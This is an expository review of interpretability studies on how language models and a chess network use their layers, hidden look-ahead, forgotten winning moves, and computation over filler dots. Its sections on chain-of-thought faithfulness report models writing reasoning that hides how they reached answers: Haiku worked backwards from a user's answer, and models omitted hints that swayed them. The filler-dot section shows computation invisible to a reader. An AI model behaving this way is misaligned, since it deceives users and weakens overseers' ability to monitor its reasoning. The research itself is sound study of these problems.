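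Li and colleagues distinguished the two procedures by altering activations. They changed the first rearrangement in a list, then restored the original activations for the beginning of the list at one layer. At deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to recover the original answer, as expected from the associative algorithm. In models with the second procedure, restoring too little produced answers that were wrong about whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd. Probes could read the even-or-odd result from the early or middle layers of these models. Some attention heads in these models, but none in the associative models, attended specifically to the odd rearrangements.

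Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on lists up to about the length they were trained on, and accuracy then fell steeply. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer lists than the others did. In the other models, the even-or-odd result stayed correct at greater lengths than the full answer did.

Small differences in training, sometimes only in the order of the data, affected which procedure a model learned. GPT-2 models were divided about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text and the even-or-odd procedure if they had not. Li and colleagues could also steer models to the even-or-odd procedure by first training them to predict whether the total was even or odd. This worked even in Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm.

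The researchers caution that their tests check for signs each procedure must produce, so the real mechanisms may be more complicated. They also trained their models specifically for this task and leave open whether language models use similar procedures to follow a story or a piece of code.

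## Whether harder problems and longer answers use more internal computation

A language model runs every token through all its layers, but a hard problem may put more of them to use than an easy one. A step that needs an earlier result has to happen in a later layer, so a question with four dependent steps should use later layers than a question with two. If more complex outputs involved more complex computation, measurements should show this difference.

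### Skipping layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined whether harder problems use more internal computation in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped individual layers and measured how much the other layers depended on them.

1. They run a prompt normally and record the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream.
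2. They run the prompt again without layer s, so that the next layer receives the same input that s received.
3. For every later layer l, they calculate

change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where c is the vector that layer l adds in the normal run, c′ is the one it adds when s is missing, and the bars stand for a vector's length. A result of 0 means that layer l works exactly as before. The researchers take the largest change over all tokens and prompts, because a model might use some late layers only on rare occasions.

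Skipping a layer in the first half of the network disturbed later layers much more than skipping one in the second half, though both affected the model's next-token prediction about equally. Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had little effect, except for a few near the top. The logit lens, which reads a layer in terms of the output vocabulary, gave predictions that began to resemble the final one around halfway through the network. The researchers conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token.

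This is compatible with the evidence for hidden steps in two-hop questions, because Biran and colleagues found that the middle term and the answer both appeared, on average, in the first half of Llama 3 70B's layers.

### A depth score for problems

To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

where L is the number of layers and each e is the importance of one layer, measured by the effect of skipping it on later tokens. If the four layers of a small model have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10, or 2. If the importances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it rises to 3.

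They applied the score to MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and to MQuAKE, a set of questions that each require combining several facts. The score did not visibly change as the problems got harder or the questions required more facts, and the model used the same layers for the hardest MATH problems as for the easiest. In an arithmetic example, they replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average at each layer in turn. All the numbers in the sum mattered until about the middle of the network, and there was no sign that the model used the numbers for later steps at later layers.

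The researchers call the "complete lack of any evidence for dynamic computation" surprising and infer that models process every problem with a fixed circuit, but the experiments can't establish this. The depth score uses 20 random examples per level, and most of the other analyses use 10 problems from GSM8K. Samples this small could be enough to detect a large shift towards later layers, but a small shift might easily be missed.

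The score can also miss extra computation. It gives the average position of the important layers, so it would not change if every layer had twice the effect on a hard problem. It also counts only effects on later tokens. When a model answers immediately, it may take the last step at the position where it predicts the answer, and the score leaves out how the layers at that position affect the prediction.

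The models also differed from one another. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work separately, and the model began to combine their results across tokens only around layer 40. The conference version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds a third model family, OLMo 2.

Extra layers do seem to help models, since Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 open models, deeper ones scored higher on standard tests even after controlling for width. They suspect that a deeper model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. They tested this on only one pair of models, the 1.5-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. Linear maps trained to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's worked best between layers at the same relative depth.

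### Replies to the flat depth score

A follow-up study, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), found the same null result. It compared Qwen 2.5 models on everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME 2024). Among other things, it measured the layer at which a model switches from mostly erasing what is in the residual stream to mostly reinforcing it. The table gives this layer for two 64-layer models. The second is a version trained to write long chains of thought using outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

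| Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42 | 42 | 46 |

The switch happened at about the same layer on harder tasks and after training in long reasoning. Hu and colleagues infer that such training improves answers by making the model write more, not by deepening the computation behind each token. But a measure that hardly varies with the task may reflect a fixed feature of the network rather than how it handles a particular problem. Another of their measures, based on the logit lens, was erratic. For the smallest DeepSeek-R1 version, it gave layer 20 for HellaSwag, layer 1 for GSM8K and layer 24 for AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

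Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, reached a partly different conclusion. They suspect that Hu and colleagues missed differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. This is a strong objection, because a model may solve a hard problem by writing out more steps, each no harder than a step in an easy problem. The average computation per token would then be the same for both problems.

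Curth and colleagues used short family stories whose answer is a single token. If a story says that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories had 2 to 10 hops, with 100 stories for each number of hops. In most of the smaller models, the logit lens began to show correct answers at the same layer regardless of the number of hops. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers appeared several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones.

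They also patched activations between stories that differed in one relationship. In longer stories, the models generally passed information about that relationship to later tokens at an earlier layer, which left more layers to combine it with the rest of the story. The researchers describe all this as limited evidence. The models also got many of the long stories wrong, so the layers at which right answers appear are an imperfect measure of how long a successful computation takes.

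The theory of serial depth would predict a small difference anyway. A model can combine family relationships in pairs, as with the swaps of balls between boxes, because a son's sister is a daughter whoever the people are. Combining ten hops this way takes four rounds, compared with one round for two hops, so a model that composed the relationships perfectly might use only a few more layers for the longest stories.

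Training also affects whether models use more layers on harder problems. When Curth and colleagues trained all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the larger models in particular reached the answers to harder stories at later layers. These models also lost their general ability to write text and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers trained only the attention components, the models kept their general abilities and coped with longer stories, but reached easy and hard answers at about the same layer. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, though they examined only four examples. Transformers can evidently learn to use more layers on harder problems, but training on general text may discourage this because a model also needs layers for other parts of predicting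 text.

### Tokens that settle late

Differences in computation might show up between tokens even if they average out between problems. In the sentence "So 226 − 68 = 158 and we are done", a model might work harder to produce "158" than to produce "and". Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose a way to measure this. They apply the logit lens to every layer and compare each layer's prediction with the final one. The difference between two predictions p and q is their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

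D(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. In bits, D runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that have no token in common.

The settling depth c of a token is the first layer at which the divergence from the final prediction has fallen to a threshold g or below:

c = the smallest l for which min(D₁, …, Dₗ) ≤ g

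The researchers set g to 0.5. If c lies in roughly the last 15% of the layers, they call the token a deep-thinking token. For an answer of T tokens,

deep-thinking ratio = (number of tokens with c ≥ ⌈0.85 · L⌉) / T

In a 10-layer model, 0.85 × 10 is 8.5, which rounds up to 9, so only tokens that settle at layer 9 or 10 count. Here are invented divergences for two tokens.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
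|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "158" | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "and" | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 |

The prediction of "158" first falls to 0.5 or below at layer 9, so "158" is a deep-thinking token. The prediction of "and" settles at layer 3. If 6 of the 40 tokens in an answer settle at layer 9 or 10, the deep-thinking ratio is 15%.

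The formula is looser than the word "settling" suggests. The prediction of "and" moves away from the final layer's prediction again at layers 5 and 6, but the formula counts only the first time the divergence falls to the threshold. A prediction can also count as settled while another token still has a higher probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the final layer gives "158" a probability of 90%. A middle layer that gives "158" 20% and the other token 80% has a divergence of 0.40, which is low enough to count as settled.

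In an example from the 36-layer model GPT-OSS-120B, function words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while tokens after an operator or an equals sign settled late. The answer "13" settled earlier when the model repeated it. This pattern is consistent with late settling reflecting the work of finding an answer.

### What the deep-thinking ratio predicts

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: two sizes of GPT-OSS, each at three levels of reasoning effort, plus a DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model. They took questions from three sets of competition mathematics problems and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They sampled 25 answers to each question, sorted the answers by deep-thinking ratio into five equal-sized bins, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins.

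| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence | 0.605 |
| Number of tokens | −0.594 |

The ratio did better than length or confidence on average, but its results varied widely. The correlation was negative in 2 of the 32 combinations of model and test, reaching −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on AIME 2024. The correlation also depended on how the researchers measured the difference between predictions. Switching to Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, changed it from 0.869 to −0.698 for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that Kullback–Leibler divergence is numerically unstable.

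Grouping answers into bins makes correlations look stronger, because it averages away the differences between individual answers. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 do. A high correlation also doesn't mean that researchers can use the ratio to tell whether a single answer is right.

Accuracy also doesn't measure difficulty, so the result doesn't directly support the idea that harder problems use more layers. Models are more accurate on easy problems. If the bins mix answers to different questions, a positive correlation could even mean that easy problems have the higher ratio.

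A prediction that settles late does not necessarily take more computation. The logit lens detects an answer only once the activations express it in the form the output layer uses. Curth and colleagues found that this happens at quite different depths in model families with similar designs, early in Phi-4 and late in Qwen2.5. A late change may also be only a switch between near-synonyms such as "so" and "therefore", the kind of fine adjustment that Csordás and colleagues attribute to the second half of the network.

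The ratio can help choose among a model's answers, but it may not measure the effort that goes into solving a problem. The researchers sampled 48 answers per question from GPT-OSS-120B, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025 this scored 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half as many tokens. But they calculated the ratios from just the first 50 tokens of each answer, which worked as well as using the whole text. A model has barely restated a competition problem by that point, so the ratio may instead reflect how an answer opens, which happens to correlate with success.

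### Comparing problems and comparing tokens

The flat depth score and the deep-thinking ratio seem compatible unless both are taken to measure how hard a model works on a problem. Csordás and colleagues compared problems of different difficulty, while Chen and colleagues compared tokens within an answer and sampled answers with one another. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 100 tokens, of which 15 settle late, and a hard one in 1,000 tokens, of which 150 settle late. Depth varies greatly among the tokens in each answer, but the average depth per token is the same for both answers.

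The two measures also differ in that the depth score depends on whether later tokens use what a layer has computed, while settling depth depends on when a token's own prediction settles. A late layer can change the next token without contributing to the ones after it, and Csordás and colleagues describe most layers in the second half of the model this way.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models spread hard work over more tokens. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B had a lower deep-thinking ratio but was more accurate. The team attributes the lower ratio to the model writing more, so that each token needs less revision. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' account of long chains of thought.

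Some internal measures distinguish hard problems from easy ones. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) measures the effective dimension of a model's activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions they spread over while the model writes its answer. The study compared 43 problems from the easiest level of a MATH test set with 43 from the hardest. When one easy problem was paired with one hard problem, effective dimension correctly distinguished them 90% of the time in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 96% of the time in one with 7 billion. The larger model solved nearly half of the hard problems, so the measure wasn't just detecting failure. But models tend to write more about hard problems, and activations can spread over more directions in a longer text, so length could account for some of the difference.

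### The length of a chain of thought

Length is a more plausible measure of real computation than settling depth, because a chain of thought lets the model pass a result through its layers repeatedly. In a 36-layer model such as GPT-OSS-120B, an immediate answer can depend on at most 36 layers in succession. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the limit is about 36,000. The model uses this extra depth only if later tokens depend on results computed at earlier ones.

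Chen and colleagues print two answers that GPT-OSS-120B gave to the same geometry question from AIME 2025. The pair shows how misleading an answer's length can be.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3,725 | 27,724 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Late-settling tokens, approximately | 710 | 3,850 |

The wrong answer took more than seven times as many forward passes as the correct one and contained over five times as many late-settling tokens, so it used more total computation by any measure. After nearly 28,000 tokens of mathematics, the model abandoned its algebra and wrote that it would output a placeholder, 207, which did not follow from its earlier work.

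The negative correlation between length and accuracy is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that writing more makes answers worse. A model tends to keep writing when its reasoning has gone wrong, and hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. In a few cases the correlation was strongly positive. For GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest effort level, it was 0.871 on problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics tournament, perhaps because some of its answers were too short.

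Length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning on a set of visual puzzles with the time people spent on them. In five reasoning models, puzzles that took people longer also tended to get longer reasoning, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. At 0.30, one ranking accounts for 9% of the variation in the other. DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning, had a correlation of −0.05.

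Part of the text may be redundant because the model has already reached its solution. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that mainly shortens what a model writes after that point. Two smaller Qwen3 models trained this way wrote less and were more accurate on average than the originals, so the originals did not need all of their reasoning. A larger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, became somewhat less accurate, so some of the checking after a solution may be useful.

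Even a concise chain of thought may not describe the steps that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to check a calculation that involved multiplying a cosine by 5, and said they had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. The attribution graph indicated that Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, instead of evaluating the cosine as its text described.

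In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic looked for such gaps more systematically. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so in these cases length was a poor sign that the model had reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote.

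## When a simple or wrong output hides a complex computation

People also make the opposite inference, that a simple or wrong answer comes from a simple computation. Chess is a good way to test this because a network's whole output can be a single move, and a chess program can check whether the move is right.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible future positions. Several researchers have studied the network without the search. The network takes in one position, runs its layers once (a forward pass), and gives a probability to every legal move. It cannot try a move and examine the resulting position, so any lookahead must happen in the activations of that one pass. Even without search, the network has a rating above 2600 on Lichess, a chess website.

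Strong moves alone don't show that a chess network looks ahead. A knight that attacks two pieces at once makes a recognisable pattern on the board, and a network could learn to favour such patterns without working out the moves that follow.

### Looking ahead in one forward pass

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines a version of Leela with 109 million parameters and 15 layers. This version is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It scores each move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares where those moves end.

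In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move because the team counts each player's turn separately. If Leela chooses the knight sacrifice because of the coming checkmate, its activations at h4 should affect that choice, even though the knight never goes there.

The team started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a smaller, weaker version of it does not. They wanted positions in which look-ahead was likely, so their results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games.

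For activation patching, they altered each position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that changed Leela's answer a lot and the weaker network's answer very little, so that the patches would mostly leave simple pattern recognition alone. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the right move:

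log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the landing square of the first move also mattered, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, even the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

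Information at h4 can affect the knight move only if it reaches g6, and one attention head in layer 12 seems to carry it there. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, each of which sets how much information one square receives from another. One entry controls what the first move's landing square receives from the third's. Setting that entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.

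Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. The team found 22 heads whose attention resembles knight moves, 27 whose attention resembles bishop moves and 29 whose attention resembles rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from reading the square where the rook would land, so the network could not use them to work out what the rook would do there. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this kind of ablation lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

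The team also trained a probe to identify the third move's landing square from Leela's activations, given the first move. The probe was right 92% of the time using activations from after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

Together with the patching and ablation results, this shows that in many of these puzzles, Leela's single move depends on a move two turns later. Jenner and colleagues could not say exactly what algorithm the network follows, and they were unsure why the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect.

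Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than on a random network. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, but the effect varied widely. It was strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square. It was weak when the player's next move recaptured on the square the opponent had just moved to.

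Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela was almost equally likely to choose either. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, which is what we would expect if it considers both lines. But Cruz acknowledges that these tests cannot settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn that a certain arrangement of pieces usually leads to mate on h4 and store that fact at h4 without simulating the moves. Even then, it would be using a predicted intermediate result, and a reader who saw only the move "knight to g6" could not tell that it was.

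### Winning moves that the network discards

Leela solved all the main puzzles in these studies. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that it gets wrong. They adapted the logit lens to find which move the network would choose after each layer. The standard lens doesn't fit Leela because the network rescales the residual stream itself at every step, so they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling, and passed the result to the network's usual output stage.

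Playing these readings against one another in a tournament tested whether they were meaningful. The moves read off before the first layer earned a rating of 351. The rating rose to 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13, and the full network reached 2,268.

Although playing strength rises with depth, the network sometimes finds a winning move and then rejects it. In one puzzle, the only winning move sacrifices a rook by capturing on g4.

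| Move | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 (wins) | 71.7% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
| Rook to f1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 16.9% | 40.4% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5.0% | 23.0% |

Someone who saw only the output would think that the network had missed the sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the winning move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They applied the filters of Jenner and colleagues to the Lichess puzzles and found 8,648 forgotten positions, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required that, after the winning first move was played, the network give each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50%.

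Leela has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In the example, it gave a 97.9% chance of winning after the capture on g4 and a 73.6% chance of losing after rook to f1. This shows that the network can recognise the better position when given it as input. But these estimates came from making each move on the board and running the network again, so they don't show what the network had computed when it chose the move.

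Of the 8,648 puzzles with forgotten moves, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate.

### The shift towards safe play

The researchers suspected that late layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they borrowed formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose programmers had written explicit scores for things like king safety and threats. For each layer and each score, they calculated

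preference = the sum over all legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the score)

Suppose a layer gives 80% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 20% to one that worsens it by 30. Its preference for king safety is the weighted average, (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 2. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent or exposed the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

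To test whether this shift causes the network to discard winning moves, the researchers calculated which changes to the activations would make the final output depend less on a given score. They used ordinary games for this calculation, not puzzles. The most effective change was at layer 13, just before the last layer, and made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network played the winning move in 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random changes of the same kind had much less effect.

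This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but weaker evidence that the change simply uncovered solutions the network had already found. On a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 519 that the network had failed and spoiled 129 that it had solved. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 240 of the 519 gains came from the latter group. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so any push towards aggressive play will find some of them. The change did solve forgotten puzzles nearly twice as often, as expected if the network had already computed much of the solution, but the network may also have been closer to choosing the right moves in those puzzles before the change.

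In most of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's last layer makes the answer worse even by the standard of the network's training. Leela's developers train the network to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles, so the final output could miss the winning move and still be closer to the search results. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, and in 77.5% of the puzzles the second-last layer was closer to the search results than the final output was. On puzzles that the network solves, the last layer tends to help. A preference for safe moves presumably helps in most games, but the network also applies it to rare positions where it is wrong.

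The researchers found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but intervened on only one network. They also don't know how the network implements its preference for safety.

### Whether the middle layers worked the move out

A middle layer may rank the winning move first for a bad reason. For example, Leela's early layers tend to rank captures highly, and some captures happen to win. The definition of a forgotten puzzle makes such coincidences likely, because it requires the winning move to rank first at only one earlier layer.

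In one of the paper's examples, the solution is a queen sacrifice that captures on b1 and forces checkmate. This move already has a probability of 62.9% after layer 0, where the network has barely begun to combine information across the board. At that point, a bias toward captures is a more plausible explanation than a search for checkmate. In the final output, the move has a probability of 35.99%, just below a pawn move at 36.12%. The solution therefore counts as forgotten, but its early lead is not good evidence of complex computation.

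One of Sandmann and colleagues' two answers to this objection is that in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move is still the top choice after the last layer's attention step. Only the final MLP comes after that step, so in these cases the network keeps the solution almost to the end. This makes it less likely that the move ranked first only briefly, by chance, in an early layer, though a simple rule could also favour a move through many layers.

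Their better answer was to repeat the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single attention entry in layer 12 lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, as it had for solved ones. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. If the winning move had appeared only because the network favors captures, disrupting information about a move two turns later should have had little effect on it.

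These results describe the collection as a whole, and some of the 8,648 puzzles may involve only simple rules. The researchers ran a more direct test on puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move ranked first at the second-last layer. When they removed the one attention entry, the move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other heads may have carried the information, or the move may have had enough support from elsewhere. The filtering is also evidence against simple rules, because the weaker network gave each winning move a probability below 5%, so a rule simple enough for that network to have learned would not have found the move.

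The evidence therefore supports the claim that, in a substantial share of the 8,648 puzzles, Leela computed something about the winning continuation and used it to support the right move, but then chose another move. It does not show that Leela solved all of the puzzles and then discarded the solutions.

### Counting characters to break a line

A correct output can also look too trivial to need much computation. Much of the text on the internet has lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that continues such text has to predict where each line ends. It outputs a line break there, which most readers wouldn't notice.

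In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line. Suppose earlier lines have at most 40 characters, the current one has 35, and the next word is "mountain". A space and eight letters would bring the line to 44, so the model should start a new one. The model receives tokens, not characters, and its input doesn't specify the line width. It has to determine how long each token is, add up the lengths since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of a word it hasn't yet written.

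The researchers found internal quantities for each of these steps. The model represents the running character count as a position along a curve that occupies only a few of the residual stream's many dimensions. Nearby counts lie close together on the curve, and several attention heads each contribute part of the count. The model represents the maximum width on a similar curve.

Other attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve relative to the other. This lines up each count with a slightly larger width, so a head responds most strongly when the line is nearly full. Heads with different offsets respond at different distances from the edge, and together they estimate the space left more precisely than any one head could. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in roughly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate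 the words that fit from those that don't.

The team changed the model's predictions of line breaks by altering the activations that represent the count. They also found that inserting certain characters, such as "@@", could interfere with the heads that do the counting and disrupt the prediction, somewhat as an optical illusion disrupts a person's judgement of length.

This is a mechanism for one narrow task in one model, and a line break at the end of a paragraph doesn't require this counting. Similarly, when Haiku wrote rhymes, it had candidate words for the end of a line active before it wrote the line's first word. In both cases the model computes something about text it has not yet written, but the line break is a single character that would look the same if the model had placed it by chance.

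### Sums worked out over rows of dots

Text can be even less informative than a line break. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) had two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer questions without written reasoning. One question asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers put meaningless filler between the question and the place for the answer, such as a row of dots, the numbers from 1 upwards or the alphabet. The table compares the models' accuracy without filler and with a suitable length of it.

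| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled one | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Name a letter of a recalled word | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the models use the filler positions to work on the question. Scrambled filler helped less than orderly filler. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

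When filler is present, the position that produces the answer attends less to the question and more to the filler, which attends to the question. When DeepSeek V3 adds two recalled numbers, the logit lens tends to show the first number at the early filler dots and the second at later ones. It shows the sum in the last layers just before the answer.

To test whether the answer depends on this information, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They replaced the vectors through which the dots can affect later tokens in one question with the corresponding vectors from the other. The other question's answer rose from about 96th place among the model's predictions to about 11th. The model gave that answer in only 13% of cases, so the dots influence the answer but don't fully determine it. For sums of two recalled numbers, replacing the vectors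 at only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing them at every filler position.

The researchers also tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing them in advance. They listed the 50 tokens that the lens ranked highest at the filler positions, after subtracting what it showed for questions in general, and asked another language model to infer what the first model had been computing. The better of two such judges identified the intermediate results in 82 to 94% of the questions that the models answered correctly. The judge inferred some of these results rather than reading them directly from the list. When the researchers replaced both recalled numbers in DeepSeek's list with random ones, the judge still named the true pair 39% of the time, perhaps because the list also contained the names of elements. Without a judge, the right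 values were among the top two candidates in 35 to 85% of cases.

In these experiments the researchers supplied the dots as part of the input, but a model can also write them itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, produced its own filler in 71% of attempts when asked to. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, though a reader would see only dots or numbers before the answer.

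Filler dots give a model more positions for computing in parallel, but they don't add serial depth. Because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, it can't carry a value back to the first layer as a written intermediate result can. The longest chain of steps therefore still has to fit into one pass through the layers.

The readings for the equations are consistent with this. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 works through the intermediate values at the answer position, from lower to higher layers. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears in the readings just before the model writes it. So some of the computation behind an answer takes place at tokens, such as the dots, that have no visible connection to it.

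### What a wrong or trivial answer shows

A wrong answer doesn't show how far the model got toward the right one. In the sums that DeepSeek V3 got wrong, the two recalled numbers could generally be read from the activations at the dots, but their sum could not, so the model had found the facts and failed to add them. In many of Leela's forgotten puzzles, the winning move was the top choice until the last layer. The output is wrong in both cases, so only the activations show whether the model failed to finish the computation or failed to use its result.

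A wrong output doesn't usually hide a correct internal answer either. The results of the steering experiment on 10,000 puzzles imply that in about 60% of the puzzles Leela failed, no layer had found the solution. A claim that a model found the right answer internally needs evidence from that model, and a correct reading from one middle layer isn't enough, as the queen sacrifice on b1 shows.

This partly supports Cappelen and Dever, who object to treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks a capacity. One failure is weak evidence of a missing capacity, because something else in the network may have overridden a working process. A pattern of failures is more informative. Leela's tendency to replace sacrifices with quiet moves suggested a preference for safety, which the researchers could then test directly. If it had failed whenever a puzzle required a third move, look-ahead would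 have been a much less likely explanation of its successes.

A single trivial output reveals little about the computation behind it. A model could produce one line break by counting carefully, by guessing crudely where a sentence ends, or by chance. Correct line breaks at many different widths, with words of many lengths, are much harder to explain unless the model somehow tracks the space left on the line.
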